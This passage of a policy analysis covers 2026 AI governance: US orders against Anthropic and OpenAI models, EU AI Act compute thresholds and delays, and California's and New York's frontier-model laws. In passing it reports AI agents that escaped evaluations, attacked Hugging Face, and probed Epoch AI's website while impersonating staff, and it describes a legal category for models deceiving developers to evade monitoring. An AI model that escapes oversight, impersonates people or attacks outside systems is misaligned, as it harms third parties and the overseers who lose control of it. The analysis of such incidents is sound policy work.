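The evidence that the government retaliated against Anthropic is mixed. Anthropic received a binding order with 90 minutes to comply, while OpenAI received a request, and only Anthropic was fighting the administration in court. But officials restricted both companies' models for similar capabilities. Anthropic had also reportedly refused to pause, whereas OpenAI had been working with the White House on its release since before the controls. This difference could explain why Anthropic was treated more harshly.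 Published criteria would have let outsiders check whether the government applied the same standard to both companies.

### Did partnership fail, or had nobody tried it?

The government probably never tried partnership properly. CAISI was short of money, and the framework meant to settle the terms wasn't due until August. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, complained that officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts, leaving an "almost vibes-based system". The Pentagon dispute had already destroyed much of the trust between Anthropic and the administration.

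Yet the government and Anthropic had been working together on testing for nearly two years. American and British officials both reviewed Fable before launch, according to the think tank CEPA, and government, private and internal testers together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. The government still pulled the model three days after release.

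The partnership lacked a way to turn findings into a decision. Officials and Anthropic had not agreed on how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify a pause, and no public document set out who would judge a late warning or how fast the company had to respond. Better staffing and more trust could have filled these gaps, as OpenAI's experience suggests. Its experts were in Washington answering questions, and the matter ended without an order. But OpenAI's cooperation may have come as much from fear as from trust, because it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models.

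Even a well-prepared partnership would have had to deal with a company that heard the evidence and still refused to wait, as the administration says Anthropic did. A government can then accept the refusal or compel the company, but it needs a suitable legal power to compel it. In June the government chose to compel Anthropic, and the closest power available was an export rule about foreign military intelligence.

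### What Biden's reporting duty would have changed

President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, gave the government less control over developers' decisions than the 2026 measures did. Under the Defense Production Act, it required companies to share test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, which is the kind of weakness Amazon reported. Republicans and industry considered this requirement an overreach, according to Axios.

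| Measure | Legal basis | Developers affected | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Defense Production Act | AI companies covered by the order | None directly |
| June 2 framework, 2026 | No statute cited | Those that choose to join | Up to 30 days of government access before release to partners |
| June 12 letter, 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | Anthropic | Both models offline; Fable back on July 1 |
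| GPT-5.6 request, 2026 | None | OpenAI | Limited preview for 13 days |

If the reporting duty had still been in place when Amazon's warning arrived, officials would have had safety results from several companies. They could have checked more easily whether Fable was unusually dangerous or had a flaw common to its competitors. Several years of reading such reports might also have given the government a reason to hire the experts it lacked. But Anthropic was already sharing its models voluntarily, and a reporting duty would not have set how severe a jailbreak had to be to justify action, or given officials the power to stop a release.

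Under a duty to report, though, a developer can launch its model once it has sent in its results, without waiting for officials to be satisfied. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by June 29, some in an industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach longed for a return to Biden-style regulation.

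## How fixed AI rules go out of date

Biden's reporting duty didn't last long enough to show how well it would age. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps researchers use to measure computation. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to have passed that threshold was xAI's Grok-3, which came out a month after Trump rescinded Biden's order.

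The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is beginning to go out of date. A law like this can become outdated in four ways. The trigger for its rules can stop tracking risk, or its categories can miss a new kind of system. Its deadlines can arrive before the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Its scope can exclude the place where the danger has moved, such as a developer's own test environment.

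### A threshold that stands still

Article 51 of the Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and presumes that a model trained with more than this has the "high impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk (ai-act-law.eu).

The compute used in frontier training runs has meanwhile kept growing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, puts the doubling time at about six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would be about 1/64 of the frontier three years later, after six doublings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates slightly faster growth of 4.6 times a year, which would put the threshold at about 1/97 of the frontier (1/4.6³).

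Actual models have followed roughly this path. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, about twice the EU threshold. Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 46 times the threshold, and came out six months before the EU's duties for such models began to apply.

A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year. In April 2025, about 30 models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 these counts would rise to 165 (90 percent range 103 to 306) and 81 (45 to 148). They projected the world's total AI computation, assumed what share would go to training models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions of earlier years.

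The latest public count is too old to test the forecast. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it can't rule out, but the list ends with models from mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 must be higher. The list already includes models that are no longer at the frontier, such as Inflection-2 and the first Mistral Large. Epoch AI considers only nine of the 33 compute estimates high-precision. When developers publish too little, it often estimates compute from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore easily be under the threshold.

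Not all of these models will fall under the Act. Kumar and Manning point out that some are available only in countries such as China, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the Act may also cover companies that substantially modify someone else's model, and the forecast leaves these companies out.

The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 obliges it to do so "when necessary". In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also wanted companies to be able to rebut the presumption (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Nine months later the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens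 of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

If training computation doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would keep it up to date for less than two years. A relative threshold would be steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that one covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would apply to a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. But to tell whether the rule applied, a developer would need to know how much computation its rivals had used. A dangerous model would also stop being covered as soon as somebody trained a much larger one.

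### Computation that the threshold doesn't count

Training computation also misses much of what makes recent models capable. Reasoning models use extra computation each time they run, working through long chains of intermediate steps or trying a problem repeatedly. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 5 percent of attempts, and its user can test each attempt automatically. The chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The user pays for 50 times as much computation as for a single attempt, but the computation used to train the model hasn't changed.

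In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) uses hypothetical figures to show how large the effect could be. A capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may require only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with extra computation while running. Training the second model would use a tenth of the EU threshold. Ansari also compared the EU's threshold, Biden's and the UK's emerging approach, and found that none addressed computation at the time of use.

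This kind of computation is becoming more important. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running AI agents was growing by a factor of 4.6 a year, compared with 2.6 for computing capacity.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that the Act's wording can cover the change. Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for a model's training, and regulators would have to interpret that phrase very broadly to include computation used when people run the model. Caputo also expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because the Act's other tests for systemic risk give busy regulators no clear cutoff.

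Correcting one of the threshold's errors makes the other worse. Training runs keep growing, so the threshold covers too many ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it. But it also misses some capable models because they do more of their computation after training, when people use them, and a higher threshold would miss more of these.

Defenders of compute thresholds keep them because the alternatives are harder to apply. Large training runs need data centres and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict access to the chips, and anyone can compare two compute totals. A developer can also calculate the total before training ends, whereas officials can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Most of the researchers Ansari surveyed therefore want to keep thresholds as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do.

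This is a good argument for a filter that only flags models for officials to examine, since a false alarm then wastes a few days of their work. The EU threshold also imposes the full set of duties on the developer of any model that passes it. The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold only if it knows about the model, and the developer has little reason to draw attention to it.

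### Categories that miss new kinds of AI

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI by its intended use. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, while a spam filter didn't. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, fitted this scheme badly because the same product could screen applicants, write code and explain chemistry. Legislators were still negotiating the bill, so they could add a separate set of duties for general-purpose models before adopting the Act in June 2024. If they had finished two years earlier, the EU would have needed to amend the Act to regulate ChatGPT.

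The added duties have also begun to go out of date. They apply to "models", which Caputo thinks was a reasonable choice at the time but fits poorly now that systems and agents are becoming significant sources of risk. Ansari notes that much of an agent's ability can come from the software around the model, which gives it tools and a memory. The maker of that software may be a small company that has never trained a model and doesn't think of itself as an AI developer under the Act. The EU's code of practice tries to cover some of this gap, but it can't extend the law it explains.

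The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, filled another gap in its list of banned practices. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Lawmakers attributed the addition to "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption. But such apps existed well before 2024, and the main change was in how many people used them. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, almost two and a half years after the Act's adoption.

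### Deadlines without standards

The same regulation postponed the largest part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems. These duties cover AI used in hiring, education, credit, policing and similar areas, and include requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. The Act states these requirements in broad terms. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards that supply the technical detail, and the law presumes that a company following them complies.

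The standards fell behind almost from the start. The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the European Commission's second request to the standards bodies, and the 2026 regulation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with most high-risk duties to start in August 2026 |
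| September 2024 | CEN and CENELEC report significant delays |
| Spring 2025 | The Commission moves the standards deadline to August 2026 |
| September 2025 | The standards committee expects its first standards in the second half of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the duties |
| July 27, 2026 | The postponement enters into force |

By spring 2025, the standards were due in the same month that the duties were to take effect, so companies would have had no time to redesign their products to meet them. In October 2025, the standards bodies adopted what they called exceptional measures to finish the work by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of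 Standards* (2025).

The postponement took effect six days before the August 2026 deadline. It delayed the duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring and policing until December 2, 2027. It also delayed the duties for AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cooley.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

In the regulation's recitals, its official statement of reasons, lawmakers attributed this delay to late standards, guidance and appointment of national authorities. Little of the delay came from AI overtaking the rules, and lawmakers didn't argue that new models had made the duties wrong. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan needs sound data and human oversight whether the system dates from 2021 or 2026.

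Technology did contribute indirectly, because the standards were the first of their kind and technically complex. In its presentation to the Council, the committee also mentions the time needed to reach consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. These problems would have slowed the work even if AI had not advanced after 2023.

The influence of politics is harder to separate. In June 2025 Poland planned to propose a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to other EU governments. The US Chamber of Commerce strongly supported the mechanism, and Helzer and Torres (2025) wrote for the Chamber that the Act "is not ready". Out-Law News reported that a group of business leaders asked for a two-year pause. The AI changes were also part of a general campaign to simplify EU law. From February 2025 the Commission put forward ten packages on subjects including agriculture, chemicals and cars,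 according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Act would probably have come under pressure even if its standards had been finished on time.

The business leaders also wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties started on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later as planned. The code of practice explaining them had come out in July 2025. Both sets of duties faced similar lobbying, but only the set with a finished explanatory document kept its date, which suggests that the missing standards mattered more than the lobbying did. The comparison isn't perfect, because the general-purpose duties fall on far fewer companies, most of them foreign, and European governments had less reason to protect those companies.

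According to Kiorri's *The EU simplified its toughest AI law* (2026), critics saw the outcome as a concession to large technology companies, while supporters described it as a practical way to cut red tape. Verfassungsblog's commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) objected instead that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and left businesses as overregulated as before.

The new dates could fail in the same way as the old ones. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. Tying the start date to readiness prevents the duties from starting before the standards are ready, but it lets slow drafting delay the law indefinitely. Fixed dates let companies plan. If the standards appear by the end of 2026, companies will have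 about a year to apply them before the first duties start.

Postponement also lets more systems escape the high-risk duties, which generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly. The 2026 regulation clarifies that once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling identical ones. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that some of the most sensitive systems could remain outside the law permanently. Frequent updates will bring many of them under the law, but the exemption gives companies a reason not to improve old systems.

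### Risks that arise before release

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when a company puts it on the market. The agent incidents of 2026 happened before that point, during testing. The Hugging Face attack is the best known. In a smaller case in October, agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

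Whether the Act covers such events depends on a few phrases. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), applies the law to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. The definition of such a model, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a narrow reading, an unreleased model that escapes from a test isn't yet a general-purpose model, so the Act doesn't require its developer to assess or report the risk.

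Others read the law more broadly. Ansari cites Matteo Pistillo, who concludes that the Act applies to AI systems a company uses internally, with only narrow exceptions. This reading has support in the text, because the Act also covers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes a company's own use. But Article 2 uses that phrase only for systems, not for general-purpose models, and the duties on systemic risk apply to the models. One of the Act's recitals partly closes this gap by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer might struggle to rely on that exception if its model writes most of the code for its commercial products, but would have a better case if it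 were only measuring a new model's hacking skills.

The Hugging Face attack shows how awkward the distinction is. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on general release two days before the attack began, while the other model involved was unreleased. If Sol was on sale in the EU, the exclusion for models not yet on the market no longer covered Sol but could still have covered the unreleased model.

Excluding research made sense as long as a model could do little harm without a user. Universities and start-ups build many prototypes that never leave the laboratory, and a duty to assess each one would discourage harmless work. But an agent with tools and internet access can harm outsiders while its developer is still finding out what it can do. A narrower exclusion could exempt ordinary experiments but require precautions once a developer gives a highly capable model the means to act on other people's systems.

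### Rules and pledges that state a goal

Other parts of the Act have held up better. The duties to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks don't depend on how a developer made its model capable, so they fit a reasoning model as well as they fitted GPT-4. Similarly, the new ban on intimate images requires state-of-the-art safeguards that demonstrably work for any system that could foreseeably produce such images. As filters improve, providers will have to use better ones without an amendment to the law.

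The high-risk duties are also mostly stated as goals, so companies needed standards to know what to do. The broad wording kept the text of the law from going out of date but left companies dependent on standards that arrived late. Caputo accepts that rules need some specificity to mean anything, but warns that too much can become a trap as technology changes. Broad duties may suit frontier developers better than most companies, because a firm with a large safety team can work out for itself what a sensible evaluation involves.

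Partnerships avoid some of these problems. AISI doesn't need a compute threshold because it can ask for any model that worries it, though the developer has to agree. But informal documents also go out of date if they contain fixed reference points. The July 2023 White House pledges took that summer's models as their baseline, so by 2026 they covered models far from the frontier. The EU's threshold has drifted in the same way. The pledges also listed the concerns of 2023, such as unmarked AI-generated images, and included no promise to stop agents from breaking out of tests. The White House accord added that promise only after the incidents had happened.

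Nobody had a duty to revise the 2023 pledges in the meantime, but the Commission is legally obliged to keep its threshold current, and member states and outside experts can cite that obligation when they press it to act.

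## Laws written to be updated, and how they are enforced

A legislature that expects its rules to become outdated can leave the technical detail to others who can update it faster. The EU's AI Act leaves some of this detail to the Commission and some to a code of practice. California and New York leave most of it to the developers and require each one to follow the safety framework it has written.

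### Letting officials change a number

The AI Act's compute threshold is written into the statute, but the Commission can change it through a delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the new text, and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents national governments. They can block the text but not amend it, and the new threshold becomes law if neither objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

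A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP adopted by the Commission on January 10 could therefore take effect in mid-April, or in mid-July if Parliament wanted more time. An ordinary amendment isn't always much slower. The one that postponed the Act's high-risk duties took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Using a delegated act also doesn't resolve disagreement over what the new threshold should be.

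### A code that explains the duty

The code of practice for general-purpose models lets the EU change what counts as good compliance without changing the legal duty. Providers that sign and follow the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't sign have to persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. If the code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach turns out to be too long, the drafters can shorten it without amending the Act.

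A code can't create duties that the law doesn't contain, though, and companies will dispute which requirements go beyond the law. The Act lets a provider evaluate its own model. According to CSIS, the final code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider can't find suitable experts. Industry complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". The exception for providers that can't find experts could matter a good deal while so few people are qualified to evaluate models.

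### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

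Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include the capability levels it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies at each level, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally. It must comply with that framework. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A large developer that weakens its framework therefore has to explain why, as Anthropic chose to do when it dropped its safety guarantee.

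State officials receive some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

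A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, which explains why Covino and colleagues thought it fell below the reporting threshold. To make similar attacks reportable, legislators would have to add a category for unauthorised access to third parties' systems.

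The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of these incidents. The company may not retaliate if they report evidence of a serious danger, or of a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. Government testers can't easily learn of warnings raised only inside a company, so these reports may be more useful than another published document.

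Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53. The penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to large developers. A start-up with plenty of investment but little revenue could train a frontier model and be required to report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it fails to report them.

### How New York's law differs

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and much of the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It applies from January 1, 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

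| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Start of 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
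| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York counts its reporting deadline from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't postpone the deadline by keeping its internal inquiry open.

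California and New York also provide for updates to their laws differently. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Such verification is difficult. CSIS found that as of May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10²⁶ operations, all from xAI or OpenAI. The department can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass any amendment. New York's office can write rules itself, including new requirements to report or publish information, but it can only recommend changes to the Act's text, in a yearly report that starts in 2028.

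In New York, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement of its ownership and contacts and pays its share of the costs of the office that supervises it. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. This is closer to registering a company than to licensing a model, because the filing includes no test of whether the model is safe.

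Both laws lost their toughest provisions before passage. New York's maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier version would also have required developers to withhold high-risk models, CSIS reports, but the final text does not.

### Holding a company to its own rules

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may give them a reason to keep those frameworks vague. A developer that promises to stop work when a model passes a named test risks a fine if it continues, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" risks almost nothing. SaferAI had already found most frameworks vague before any state could enforce them.

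The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 illustrates this. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy the law. The framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

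OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, under which Astra's hacking ability was rated "critical", the highest level. The Midas Project counters that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, which the summer's escapes had made the most pressing danger. The allegation is not a legal finding, and a court might accept the published assessments as close enough. Tyler Johnston, the project's founder, described the law's design to Fortune by saying, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are." The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had chosen specific rules. A promise merely to monitor emerging risks would have left no missing tiers to point out.

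A large developer must address all ten subjects in its framework, including internal use, even if the topic is awkward. It also can't make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows the framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Because New York requires detail, its attorney general could argue that a framework made up of generalities doesn't comply, though no court has yet decided how much detail is enough.

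Supporters also see disclosure as a first stage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. A legislature could, for instance, take the clearest thresholds any company has published and make them the minimum for everyone. This defence fails if that later regulation never follows. It would also fail if companies loosened the wording of their frameworks after the first fine, though the duty to publish and justify changes would at least make that easy to see.

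Outside audits would solve only part of the problem. Illinois has passed a similar law, S.B. 315, that requires third-party evaluation. An auditor could have caught missing risk tiers before release, but can do little with a framework that contains no definite commitments.

### Europe's enforcement powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had powers over general-purpose models, whatever their developers have promised. Its AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its availability in the EU. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, while California would need hundreds of separate violations to reach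 a similar sum.

These are also the intermediate penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needed. An official can start by requesting documents in a letter, then move on to an evaluation, a fine, and finally a restriction on sales, and the company knows the order in advance. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the office's reach to products that a developer builds on its own model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also clarified the office's powers to inspect companies remotely or on site, and let it recover its costs when it establishes a violation.

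The Commission has so far used only the first of these steps. In late August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls these the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations, and asked whether any victims were in the EU.

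Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The court in such a case would have to decide whether the Act applies to models that are still being tested. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exclusion for research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting that reading in October. If the Commission loses, the Act's large penalties won't cover the year's most serious incidents. Europe would then have to amend the Act, because neither a delegated act nor a new code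 can widen its scope.

### California takes OpenAI to court

California moved faster, though not necessarily under its new law. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The state alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

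California's attorney general calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, and states used it against polluters and opioid makers long before SB 53. The case is therefore weak evidence that SB 53's own penalties work, and better evidence that general law can reach conduct that a specialised statute's definitions may be too narrow to cover.

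Enforcing the law in court also affects accountability, because a court will hear the state's evidence and OpenAI's answer, and either side can appeal. The White House's private talks with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 and its public rebuke of Anthropic over the visa applications offered neither a hearing nor an appeal. But a contested suit can take years, and the models in dispute will be obsolete before it ends.

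### New conduct or existing practice

There is little evidence that these laws changed what developers do. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, and New York's legislature used almost the same sentence. Both complained that some companies disclosed too little and too inconsistently. CSIS compared nine texts and found the same four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It also found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. Most of the bills that went further failed or lost their stricter clauses.

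Putting existing practice into law still has some value. It binds new entrants that never joined a voluntary scheme, and it stops signatories from quietly withdrawing. Nobody could penalise the Seoul signatories that failed to publish a framework, but a large developer that failed to publish one in California could now face a fine.

Some duties go beyond the old pledges, including the quarterly summaries on internal use, the incident deadlines and the compulsory justification for changes. These are the hardest for outsiders to assess. Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records laws. California will publish anonymised incident totals from 2027, which will show how many reports it received but not which companies sent them.

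OpenAI's new framework is the clearest visible change. The company wrote it because of regulation, and it added loss of control to the dangers OpenAI has committed to rate. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did not put that change into practice for at least three releases. That is a reason to judge such laws by what companies do at the next release rather than by how many frameworks they publish.

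The incidents of 2026 may have influenced developers' attitudes more than the statutes did. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. A company that expects stricter rules has an interest in shaping them, and OpenAI made its request while Bonta was investigating it. Even so, the episode weakens the argument that developers will always resist binding duties.

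### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed going further than the states. Senator Mark Warner's proposal for an AI Safety Board would provide for access to new models 45 days before release, with or without the developer's consent. That is 50% longer than the maximum in the June executive order. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide for the compulsory shutdown of a model that had already proved dangerous. That idea had been losing support. A shutdown provision was among the most controversial parts of California's vetoed SB 1047, and CSIS found none in the later state bills it examined.

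The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is closer to the state laws. According to CSIS, its frontier AI section uses the same core measures as those laws and has private organisations verify compliance. In exchange, the draft would override state laws on AI development for three years. Companies would then follow one set of rules instead of several. But if the federal version were weaker, or its enforcer had no staff, the states could not make up the difference until the three years ended.

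OpenAI called that draft a productive step. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, writes that the company wants states to pass matching laws until Congress acts, with CAISI leading the testing and private auditors checking compliance. Lehane argues that states shouldn't attempt highly technical reviews. This suits OpenAI, which would rather satisfy one agency than fifty, but few states could recruit people qualified to do the reviews.

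None of these proposals has become law, nor has the FRONTIER Act, another bill on the subject. The administration opposes a statute, so passage is unlikely for now. The federal proposals still serve as something of a threat, because the companies that signed the White House accord know what Congress could turn to if the accord fails.

### A mandatory test needs a tester

A right to test models is only as useful as the testing an agency actually does. Suppose an agency has three teams and each needs eight weeks to examine a model properly, so together they can examine about 19 models a year. If the law sends them 40, they must skip about half or spend less than four weeks on each. Eight weeks is a modest allowance, since AISI spent about four months on OpenAI's biological safeguards alone.

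The effect of a review backlog depends on whether developers must wait for a result before release. Under a rule like the 45-day period, if the developer is free to release once the time is up, an overworked agency will let models through after a superficial check, and the public may believe that officials have approved them. If the developer has to wait, a small agency budget can hold up a whole industry, and officials would come under pressure to let favoured companies jump the queue. A statute can limit both problems by specifying which models the agency must examine first and by extending the deadline only when testers give a written reason.

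SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this difficulty by not giving any official the job of testing models. Neither law gives the offices that receive companies' summaries the power to check them by examining the models. The EU did give its AI Office the power to evaluate models, so its weak point will be staffing. Reading more than 30 companies' replies to the August requests will take a lot of skilled work before anyone runs a test.

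One answer is to charge developers for the cost of supervision, as New York does. A testing agency funded this way could grow with the industry without a new appropriation each year. Legislators would have to set the charge by formula, as with New York's pro rata shares, so that no company could threaten to withhold its money. But funding wouldn't remove the shortage of people. For the next few years, any compulsory testing scheme in the United States or Britain would probably rely on the staff of CAISI or AISI, who learned the work through voluntary agreements with the companies they would then inspect.

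## An industry standards body under government supervision

Governments struggle to hire people who can test frontier models, and the companies that employ such people have a stake in the results. One proposal meant to solve both problems is a private body, funded by developers and supervised by a public agency, that would set safety standards and test models against them. The best-known version is modeled on how the United States regulates stockbrokers.

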